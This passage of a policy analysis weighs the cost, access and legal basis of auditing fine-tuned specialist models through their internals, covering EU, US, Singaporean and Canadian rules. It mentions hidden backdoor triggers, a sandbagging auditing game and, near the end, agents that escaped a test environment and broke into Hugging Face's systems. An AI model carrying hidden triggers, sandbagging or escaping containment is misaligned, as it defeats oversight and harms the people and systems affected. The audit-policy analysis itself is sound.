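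Banks are also interested. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Large banks already employ people to check the models behind loans and trades, so they are better placed than most deployers to try such methods. But discussing a monitoring method does not establish that Barclays uses evidence from a model's internals to approve or reject it.

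Very few of these cases concern specialist models. The clearest is Ant Group's system for flagging harmful answers from its medical model, AntAngelMed. There seems to be no published case of a hospital, bank or regulator approving or refusing a specialist model because of what someone found in its internals.

### What one audit would cost

Suppose a vendor wants an internals-based audit of a triage model with 7 billion weights. The audit consists of a linear probe, a set of patching experiments and a new SAE trained on 400 million tokens (Wu and Che's figure).

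The computing is easy to estimate. Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so

GPU time ≈ 2 × weights × tokens ÷ operations per second

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the auditor gets a fifth of that, collecting the activations for the SAE takes

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁸) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴) = 28,000 seconds

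or 7.8 hours. Training an SAE with 65,536 features on those activations adds another 1.8 hours. For the patching, the auditor takes 200 pairs of 300-token messages and replaces each of 1,056 components in turn, which makes 211,200 runs and 1.2 hours of computing. The probe needs about a minute of model time for 3,000 messages, and the table allows an hour for loading the model and fitting a probe at every layer.

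An AI model can propose names for the SAE's features. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The estimate assumes 2,000 input and 300 output tokens per feature. It also assumes hourly rates of $4 for a rented H100, $150 for a clinician and $200 for an auditor.

| Item | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
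| Labels for 3,000 messages | Two clinicians, two minutes each per message (200 hours) | $30,000 |
| Auditor's time | 160 hours | $32,000 |
| Names for SAE features | 131 million input and 20 million output tokens | $1,800 |
| Linear probe | 1 GPU-hour | $4 |
| Activation patching | 1.2 GPU-hours | $5 |
| New SAE | 9.6 GPU-hours | $38 |
| Failed runs, repeats and work on the base model | 35 GPU-hours | $142 |
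| Total | | About $64,000 |

Labor accounts for 97% of the total cost and GPUs for 0.3%. If an H100 cost $20 an hour instead of $4, the bill would rise by less than $800. Tools that save computing therefore save little money on a model of this size, unless they also reduce the time people spend naming and checking features.

The auditor's 160 hours are the least certain figure in the table. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours per model, and did worse than chance. They also had no clinical data to prepare and no formal report to write for a hospital. An audit that turned up a puzzling feature could easily take twice the 160 hours.

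The labels are worth paying for anyway as a behavioural test. Without them, the internal part of the audit costs about $34,000.

### How this compares with other checks

Automated red-teaming costs far less. If each transcript used 50,000 input and 5,000 output tokens, an exercise on the scale of Treutlein and colleagues' 2,100 transcripts would cost about $1,300 at Fable 5.2's price, plus $400 for two hours of a reader's time. A swap test that changes only the patient's age or sex would take a few hours to write and cost a few dollars to run on a model this small.

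In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system €3,000 to €7,500, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. These forecasts were for an average system worth about €170,000. The internal part of the audit would cost at least four times the Commission's upper estimate for verification. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's standard fee for a 510(k) application, the usual route to market for AI medical devices, was $26,067 in fiscal year 2026. The fee covers the agency's review but not the applicant's cost of producing the evidence.

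The cost of clinical validation varies too much for one number to be useful. Having clinicians label 3,000 old messages is a small validation study and costs $30,000. A study that follows patients across several clinics needs staff at each site, ethical approval and months of follow-up, so it would normally cost much more than the whole audit. It would also show whether patients do better when the clinic uses the tool, which no probe can show.

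Whether $64,000 is expensive depends mainly on how many deployers share it. For a vendor with 100 clinics as customers, it is $640 per clinic. A hospital that fine-tuned a model for its own use would pay all of it, and at least part of it again after each retraining.

### Deployers who have no weights to hand over

A clinic that fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface can call the model by its ID but doesn't have the weights. It can supply the labelled messages in the table, but it can't run the probe, the patching or the SAE. If a rule required internal evidence, the clinic would have to depend on the provider's goodwill or would be pushed towards a base model with open weights. Open weights solve the problem only for whoever does the fine-tuning, because if the clinic buys a finished tool, the vendor still holds the adapter.

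Even leading outside evaluators usually work without access to weights. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had ten business days to query Claude Mythos 5.1 and see its reasoning, according to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 (2026) again relied on API access and information from the company.

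That may be enough to judge whether a model can automate research, which was METR's question, but it would not be enough for probes or patching. This is the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

#### Audits by the provider

The simplest remedy is for the provider to run the audit. It already has the specialist and the base model. If it hosts thousands of fine-tunes of the same base, it can build one set of tools and use it on all of them. It would need the clinic's labelled messages, which would require an agreement about patients' data.

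The provider would have a conflict of interest, because it would be examining a product it earns money from. Anthropic's system cards contain many unflattering findings, so self-examination has some value, but outsiders still caught incidents that Anthropic's own tests missed. Using a developer's own models as investigators is a smaller concern. Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude had written them, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A provider could check for this bias by having another company's model repeat the review.

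A regulator could test a provider's audits without seeing any weights by posing as a customer, submitting fine-tuning jobs with planted flaws and counting how many the provider flags. If the provider caught 18 of 20, the audit's sensitivity to flaws of that kind would probably be between 68% and 99%. Submitting harmless jobs as well would show the rate of false alarms. The test would cost little and would give buyers a measure of audit accuracy that no provider now publishes.

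#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a locked computing environment in which an auditor can work on a model but cannot copy it. The provider loads the weights of the specialist and its base model. The auditor submits code and test messages, and the enclave runs them and returns only agreed kinds of results, such as an AUROC or the size of a patching effect. This gives the auditor what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Seth and Sankarapu draw on research into such arrangements for their proposed pilots.

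The hard part is deciding what the auditor may take out of the provider's environment. The activations for one SAE take up about 3.3 terabytes, more than 200 times the size of the model, so the auditor has to do nearly all the analysis inside that environment. If the provider's staff must approve each result, the auditor can confirm a suspicion written down in advance but will struggle to investigate an unexpected finding. Tight output rules therefore suit probes and patching better than open-ended work with an SAE.

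The auditor also has to know that the model in the enclave is the one that will answer patients. Anthropic's white-box findings on Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot, and METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, so a mismatch can arise without any intent to deceive. The auditor could send the same few hundred prompts to the enclave and the live product and compare the probabilities of the answers, but would have to repeat this after every update.

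#### On-site work and trade secrets

An auditor can instead work at the provider's office, on the provider's machines. This requires no new technology, and the engineers who built the model are nearby to answer questions. It also lets the provider control the tools and the timetable. On-site work suits a few large developers better than hundreds of small vendors, many of whom rent their computers.

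Developers sometimes agree to deeper access. After its evaluations, METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it had much more internal information for that assessment. A company as large as Anthropic can spare staff to help outside assessors, but a health-software firm with 20 employees may not be able to.

Vendors have good reasons to guard their weights. When a specialist model consists of an open base model and a LoRA adapter, the adapter is the vendor's product. For a model with 7 billion weights, the adapter may be smaller than 100 megabytes, and a rival who obtained it could offer the same service the next day. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so a copy of the weights might reveal patients' information. These are reasons not to give auditors a copy, but they apply much less to audits done in a secure enclave or under supervision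 at the vendor's site.

### Too few auditors

Even if the access problem were solved, very few people would be available to do the audits. Seth and Sankarapu consider four organisations when they assess what independent verifiers can achieve: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. All four concentrate on the most advanced general models.

Auditing 1,000 specialist models at 160 hours each would take 160,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 94 people for a year. If vendors retrained their models every quarter and each version needed a new audit, the work would take about 376 people. Anyone qualified to do it could also get a job at an AI company, which would probably push the hourly rate above the $200 in the table.

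AI auditors could reduce the hours people spend on an audit, and Anthropic's AI investigator already does the first reading of the internal evidence. However, the agent in AuditBench often ignored the right clue after its tools had found it. For now, an automated audit needs a person who can recognise a good lead, and training such people would take years.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 specialist models have a serious hidden flaw. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 9 of those 10. It also flags about 50 of the 990 sound models. Only 9 of the roughly 59 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

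The result depends heavily on how common flaws are, and nobody has measured that for commercial specialists.

| Flawed models in 1,000 | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Someone must investigate each flag. If that takes another 160 hours, or $32,000, the follow-up in the middle row costs about $1.9 million, including $1.6 million spent on sound models. The first round of audits costs $64 million, so the combined cost is about $7.3 million for each flawed model caught. If a provider's shared tools could screen each model for $500 with the same error rates, that figure would fall to about $260,000. Nobody has shown that a cheap screen can achieve those rates, but the potential saving is large enough that testing one is a better investment than auditing every specialist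 in full.

Investigations also delay sound products. If each investigation takes a month, the owners of 50 sound products each lose a month of sales, and patients wait a month longer for any triage tool that is better than the telephone queue it replaces.

A second test could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and failed independently of it, it would flag 8 of the 9 flawed models and only 2 or 3 of the 50 sound ones, and 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Independence would be hard to achieve, though, because the harmless behaviors that triggered the probes in the sandbagging game might also trigger a second probe trained on similar data.

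Behavioural tests raise false alarms too, but these usually take less work to settle. When a red-teamer reports that a triage model called a heart attack routine, the report includes the message, and a nurse can judge it in a minute. A flag from a probe doesn't come with an example, so the auditor has to look for an input that makes the model misbehave, and may find none in 160 hours. The regulator must then decide whether to keep a product off the market when nobody has seen it fail.

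## What existing laws and audit regimes require

None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States, Singapore or Canada makes approval of a specialist model depend on internal evidence. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It lets an outside assessor examine a model's weights, but only for some products and only after every other reasonable check has proved insufficient. Elsewhere, regulators rely on documents and test results. American bank regulators recently left generative AI out of their guidance on checking models.

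### High-risk specialists under the EU AI Act

The Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that put these systems on the market or into service under their own names. Whether a specialist model is high-risk depends on its use, not its training method. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

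These duties have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses including credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for uses including medical devices, according to the business federation FEDIL.

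The table shows how the rules apply to five kinds of specialist model. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

| Specialist | Duties start | Who assesses it before sale | Outside access to parameters before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring model | 2 December 2027 | The provider | None |
| CV-ranking model | 2 December 2027 | The provider | None |
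| Face-recognition model | 2 December 2027 | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards | Last resort |
| Triage model in a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | A notified body | Last resort |
| Contract-review model for a business | No high-risk duties | Nobody | None |

The official standards in the third row will matter for every high-risk system, because a provider that follows them gains a legal presumption of compliance. They could in principle specify a check of a model's internals, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described them in July as still to come. Which systems count as high-risk is also unsettled. The Commission released draft guidelines on this only in May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

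Many specialist models may be exempt from the duties for years. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems already on the market on the start date unless their designs change significantly later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private lender that starts using a fine-tuned model in November 2027 could keep using it indefinitely without meeting the duties. How many models stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant design change.

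Under the EU AI Act, credit and hiring models get no outside assessment before sale. Their providers use "internal control" under the European Commission's *Article 43*. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. The documentation may include evidence from the model's internals but doesn't have to.

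The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses without new legislation, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The shortage of people who can audit a model's internals could therefore give the Commission a legal reason to delay, as well as a practical one.

The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can correctly interpret the output. But Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. Under a permissive reading, a provider could comply by showing which words received the most attention, even if the model's answer depended on something else.

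### When an assessor may look inside

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body progressively deeper access:

1. The body reads the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, through a remote connection if appropriate.
3. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
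4. If it still needs more to assess compliance, and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its relevant parameters. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

Notified bodies that assess medical devices have all these powers over data, tests and parameters. The Omnibus keeps those powers and adds an examination of the provider's quality management system, with periodic audits.

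This order is sensible for most of the faults that researchers have found in specialist models. In the triage example, checking the training data (step 2) and running a padding test (step 3) would be enough to show that the model relies on message length.

The order works less well for hidden triggers. The Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against tampering with training data, where appropriate. No practical number of queries can rule out a rare trigger, so an assessor could argue from the start that tests are insufficient for this requirement. The provider could reply that the assessor hasn't exhausted the other means until it has tried every reasonable test. The question remains open because the duties don't apply yet.

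Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that access should match what an audit is meant to find out. For example, access to the weights helps an auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning undermines a language model's safeguards. Under Annex VII, however, that auditor would have to try every other method first, including those that cost far more than a probe.

Access to the parameters may also be of limited use, because an auditor needs both the specialist and its base model to compare them. The provision covers the models "of the AI system", which clearly includes the specialist but perhaps not a separate copy of its base model. If the applicant fine-tuned the model through another company's interface, it has neither set of weights to hand over.

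#### Access after a product is on sale

Market surveillance authorities, which police products after they reach the market, can examine a provider's documents and data. Article 74 also lets them see the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or been exhausted.

The source code that runs a language model may be short and already public, while almost everything the model has learned is in its parameters, or weights. Unless authorities or courts interpret "source code" to include weights, an official investigating a harmful loan model could have less access than a notified body assessing a triage tool that has caused no harm.

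The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, wider powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying general model. The Office can order the provider to give access to such a system and explain it, and can appoint outside experts to help. These powers would cover a CV-ranking product that a large AI developer built on its own model, but not medical devices or a health-software firm's fine-tune of someone else's model.

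A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a base model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 75.3*, the Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, which could include the model's weights but doesn't have to.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes a model for a high-risk use will usually become the provider of a high-risk system, and it may become one without fine-tuning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that sends CVs and a job description to a general chat system and gets back a ranked shortlist. Using the chat system for this new purpose is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

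The same company will almost never become the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, a separate legal role with its own duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Since computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens, a company fine-tuning a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to use about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Three passes through 100,000 patient messages of 300 tokens each come to 90 million tokens, about 1/55,000 of that amount.

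Freshfields explains that if the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations. Reaching it with a model of 7 billion weights would take about 800 billion tokens, still far more than any hospital would use.

Even above the threshold, the Commission asks only for documentation of the changes and the new training data. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

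The heaviest duties therefore fall on the company that knows how the model will be used, which often has little information about the base model. Under the Omnibus, when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access" for testing and validation. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

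Suppliers of models and components have a related duty to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement could provide a legal basis for an audit in a secure enclave, if the specialist's maker has enough bargaining power to get such access into the contract. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines.

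#### Updates

High-risk systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr, whose paper comes from a think tank with Apple and Microsoft among its members, uses a hiring tool to show how hard this rule is to apply. Adding video analysis and using the tool for internal promotions would probably qualify. It is less clear whether routine retraining or replacing the underlying general model with a newer version would. The answer depends largely on which changes the provider anticipated in its first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe their plans broadly.

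Replacing the base model would make most internal findings obsolete, along with any probe trained on the old model's activations. The provider might still avoid a new assessment if the first one had covered the change in advance.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's estimate of surgical risk sets the alarm threshold of another. An approved update makes the first system more accurate but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the second system misses patients it used to flag. Neither system has changed substantially. Examining either model's internals could easily miss this fault, but testing the two systems together should catch it.

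### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, even if it began as a general model. Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt. According to Konrad and colleagues, the FDA asks, among other things, whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. That is hard to establish for a language model, because it can write a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

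Most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA staff review the maker's description of the device and its performance tests, and can ask for more information. New kinds of device and the riskiest devices take other routes that demand more evidence. None of these routes specifically requires probes, patching or a comparison with the base model.

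Makers can also agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of a triage model wants to retrain it every quarter on new messages. The plan might require each version to flag at least 90% of urgent messages in a fixed test set, with no age group below 85%. Only a version that passes can go on sale without another application.

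This arrangement suits specialist models that change often, but its protection is only as good as the agreed tests. If all the urgent messages in the test set are long, every quarterly version could pass by using length to identify them. The maker could add a comparison of successive versions' internals to the plan, but the law doesn't require one.

Checks after release are weak as well. The review that Konrad and colleagues cite found that only 9.0% of AI devices had a prospective post-market study reported in their documents. Some makers may monitor their devices without recording it there, but a hospital relying on the public record usually couldn't tell.

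### Credit, hiring and bank models in the United States

American credit law comes closer than device law to requiring disclosure of what a model used. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and under Regulation B those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. According to Konrad and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that these requirements apply equally to complex "black-box" models. The bureau has since withdrawn that guidance, but the duty to give reasons remains.

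If a lender tells an applicant that the model refused the loan because of high existing debt, it is making a causal claim about one decision. The lender can test the claim by changing the debt figure and running the application again, which requires only queries to the model. A probe showing that the model encodes debt would be a poor substitute for this test. Neither the applicant nor an outside auditor gets a right to inspect the model.

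New York City requires an outside audit of some hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer can't use an automated tool that substantially assists its hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Konrad and colleagues add that the law gives rejected applicants no meaningful appeal and doesn't suspend a tool whose disparities persist. The law can cover a fine-tuned CV-ranking model, and the auditor needs only the model's results.

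#### Guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists "interpretability measures" among the ways a bank might check that a model's design is sound. This is unusually direct encouragement to examine how a model works. However, the measures need not use weights or activations, and a bank can compare the model with others instead.

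However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance clearly covers a conventional model that scores loans from ten form fields, and clearly excludes a chat model that a bank has fine-tuned to draft credit reports. Its coverage is unclear for a language model fine-tuned to return only "approve" or "refer", because the base model is generative but the specialist works as a classifier, and the guidance doesn't define "generative". Many of the specialists in this debate are generative models fine-tuned to work as classifiers.

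Under the guidance, a bank should understand the design, development data and performance of any in-scope vendor model, even if the vendor withholds the code. The bank should also evaluate any changes that adapt the model to its needs, which would include fine-tuning. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

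Despite the exclusion, banks can still check generative models voluntarily. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating them by default before the change, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. The OCC, one of the agencies involved, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. That request was still only planned on 9 July, when CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

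### Rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced general models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most extensive requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Operations used for fine-tuning count toward the threshold, but a specialist model made from a typical small open model falls far below it. The law sets no requirements for how accurately a model sorts patients or scores loans.

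California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on their models. Seth and Sankarapu describe the evidence it accepts as behavioural tests and documents. They also note that SB 53 dropped the requirement for third-party safety determinations in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer must say how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to give them its model's weights.

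Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute test some advanced models before release, but Seth and Sankarapu describe the evaluators' access as voluntary. It depends on agreements with frontier developers, so these evaluators would not normally test an open model that a health-software firm has fine-tuned.

### Singapore and Canada

Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, can be used on a fine-tuned specialist model. A company tests its own system against a set of principles and answers questions about its processes. Seth and Sankarapu describe the evidence as behavioural only, which leaves claims about hidden objectives and deception unresolved. This matters less for a triage model than for a frontier model, and it is a smaller weakness than the scheme being voluntary.

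Canada's regulator of banks and insurers takes a different approach from its American counterparts. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model and does not exclude generative AI. The guideline will therefore probably apply to a bank that fine-tunes a language model to assess loans.

The Canadian guideline sets out principles for managing models according to their risk and leaves institutions to choose their methods. The institution's own reviewers check the model, and the regulator supervises the institution. A bank could use activation patching to justify a high-risk model, but it could also use query-based explanations and tests on past loans. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) says institutions have under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions, which makes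 the guideline sound more like a demand for internal evidence than it is.

### The comparison with aircraft software

Aviation offers the best precedent for requiring evidence from inside a system. Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, engineers write tests based on the software's requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests run. The required coverage increases with the harm a failure could cause.

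| Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|
| Major | Every statement in the code |
| Hazardous | Every statement, and every outcome of every decision |
| Catastrophic | The same, plus each condition's independent effect on each decision |

Suppose a warning sounds if the landing gear is up *and* the aircraft is low, *or* if the pilot presses a test button. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for the strictest level:

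| Gear up | Aircraft low | Button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The first and second rows differ only in the gear, and the warning sounds in the first but not the second, so the gear has an independent effect. The first and third rows show the same for altitude, and the third and fourth rows show it for the button.

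Aviation needs this kind of evidence because testing alone can't show that an aircraft meets its safety targets. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand test rigs running day and night more than 340 years.

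The precedent therefore supports requiring internal evidence where a failure would be catastrophic and output tests can't show that it is rare enough. Such evidence can also expose a planted flaw. If someone added a line that disabled the warning whenever a certain code appeared, the ordinary tests would never run that line, but the coverage report would list it, and an engineer would have to explain why it was there.

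The comparison fails because a neural network doesn't store what it has learned as separate lines of code. A language model runs roughly the same sequence of multiplications for every message, so a single message can exercise nearly all of its code without revealing anything about a hidden trigger. Engineers also can't trace each weight back to a written requirement, as aviation engineers do with code.

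Researchers have tried to adapt the idea to neural networks by counting how many neurons a set of tests activates. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that raising this count led to tests that exposed fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. A regulator could require 90% neuron coverage, but meeting that threshold would offer little assurance. Aviation's rule works because engineers agree on what to measure and why a gap matters, and auditors of neural networks have no such agreement yet.

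### The comparison with medicines

Medicines are the usual counterexample, because American law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, but not an explanation of how. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer must state this on the label so that doctors know, but the drug can still be sold. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, and the way it stabilises mood is still listed as unknown on its US label.

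This supports Konrad and colleagues' view that strong evidence about outcomes can justify use without a mechanistic explanation. A typical drug trial provides such evidence by randomly assigning patients and measuring what happens to them, whereas a test on 200 old messages measures only whether a model agrees with nurses. A vendor who cites medicines as a reason to skip an internals-based audit should therefore be willing to run something much closer to a drug trial.

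Besides trial outcomes, drug regulators review a drug's chemical composition, its manufacture, its effects in animals and how the body absorbs and removes it. A company can't sell a pill with undisclosed contents, even if it performed well in a trial. For a specialist model, the nearest equivalents to this information are the identity of its base model, its fine-tuning data and a record of its training. The analogy is therefore a good argument for giving auditors outside-the-box access, though a poor one for requiring a complete account of how the model works.

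Trials miss rare harms too. Under international guidance, about 1,500 people should have taken a long-term drug for a non-life-threatening condition before it is approved. If none of them has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 500. Regulators accept this partly because they keep collecting reports after approval and can change the label or withdraw the drug.

That arrangement works less well for a model with a hidden trigger, which an attacker could use on every copy on the same day. It also works less well for a model that changes often. A drug keeps the same active ingredient, but a vendor may retrain a triage model every quarter, and a trial of the March version can't establish how the June version triages patients.

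## Ways to write a requirement

A regulator that wanted internal evidence to count towards approval would have to decide which specialist models the rule covers, what vendors must submit and who checks it. Proposals range from a mandate for every specialist model to voluntary trials. A stricter rule may not protect people better, because a vendor could comply with most of these rules without finding any faults.

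### Internal evidence for every specialist

Almost nobody defends a universal mandate. Sengupta and colleagues came closest in 2025, when they listed mandates among the ways to achieve internal transparency. The number of models is one obstacle. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models on Hugging Face, far more than the few qualified auditors could examine. Another obstacle, according to Lan and colleagues, is that the field has no standardised auditing procedures. Regulators would first have to decide who writes the guidelines and how to set minimum requirements without prescribing methods too rigidly.

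A universal rule could catch a backdoor in a product that nobody had classed as risky. But auditors would have to use the evidence properly, and *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) shows how they might not. Yoo had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages. In one version, the accompanying internal evidence, such as the names of SAE features, came from the wrong passage. The reports cited it almost as often as the right evidence (9.65 versus 10.13 citations per report). Reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct but seriously misusing evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

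The reports could be correct because the model also had the policy passage as input. Similarly, a vendor could put 20 irrelevant feature names next to a sound accuracy figure, and an official might think the names supported it. A larger model or a human expert might do better than Yoo's 7-billion-parameter auditor. A regulator could test this by putting mismatched evidence in a few files and checking whether its reviewers notice.

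### High-risk uses only

Limiting the mandate to uses such as triage and credit would reduce the number of audits and concentrate them where mistakes do the most harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives this some support, saying that outside evaluators may need grey-box or white-box access for high-stakes questions, although it concerns the most advanced general models. Basu and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that a transparent design does. For a triage model, that could mean comparing how many of the model's missed emergencies nurses catch with and without a probe's alarm.

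A rule written that way could catch ordinary clinical errors, whereas one that required only "interpretability evidence" would let a vendor submit a probe with an excellent AUROC even if the probe never helped a nurse.

Risk is also an imperfect guide to whether internal evidence is useful. A credit model that accepts only ten multiple-choice answers is high-risk, but a tester can test every possible combination of answers. A letter-drafting tool may count as low-risk even though it reads free text and could contain a backdoor. Vendors would also have a reason to describe a triage model as an inbox organiser, so that it counts as low-risk.

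### Only when a developer makes an absence claim

Seth and Sankarapu want rules to follow the way they classify claims, and Konrad and colleagues allow for cases where internal evidence is the only reliable signal. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that research papers need different support for claims about a model's behaviour than for claims about its internal causes. A rule based on this distinction would target hidden objectives and backdoors.

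A rule that vendors must verify any claim that a model has no dangerous mechanisms might be impossible to satisfy. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of verifying their absence "largely unsolved", even for open-weight models. A vendor could avoid the rule by replacing "the model has no backdoor" with "we found no backdoor in 3,000 tests". The buyer would have a more accurate statement, but the model would be no safer. To get more than that, the law would have to require some vendors to claim that dangerous mechanisms are absent, for instance before a model sends ambulances without human review.

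### A right of access

A requirement could instead guarantee auditors access and let them choose their methods. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should get more access when an audit is meant to provide more scrutiny. Leaving the choice of method to auditors suits a field where the best method changes from year to year. An auditor with the weights, the training data and enough time could look for any of the faults discussed so far.

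How much access helps depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out audits while varying their access, data and size. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

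Detection of lies by language models reached an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor might therefore need only one layer's activations, which would expose much less of a vendor's product than the weights would. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing together for each kind of audit.

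A right of access can be nearly useless without the other resources. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A triage vendor could similarly provide a model's weights for two days but no labelled messages to test the model on.

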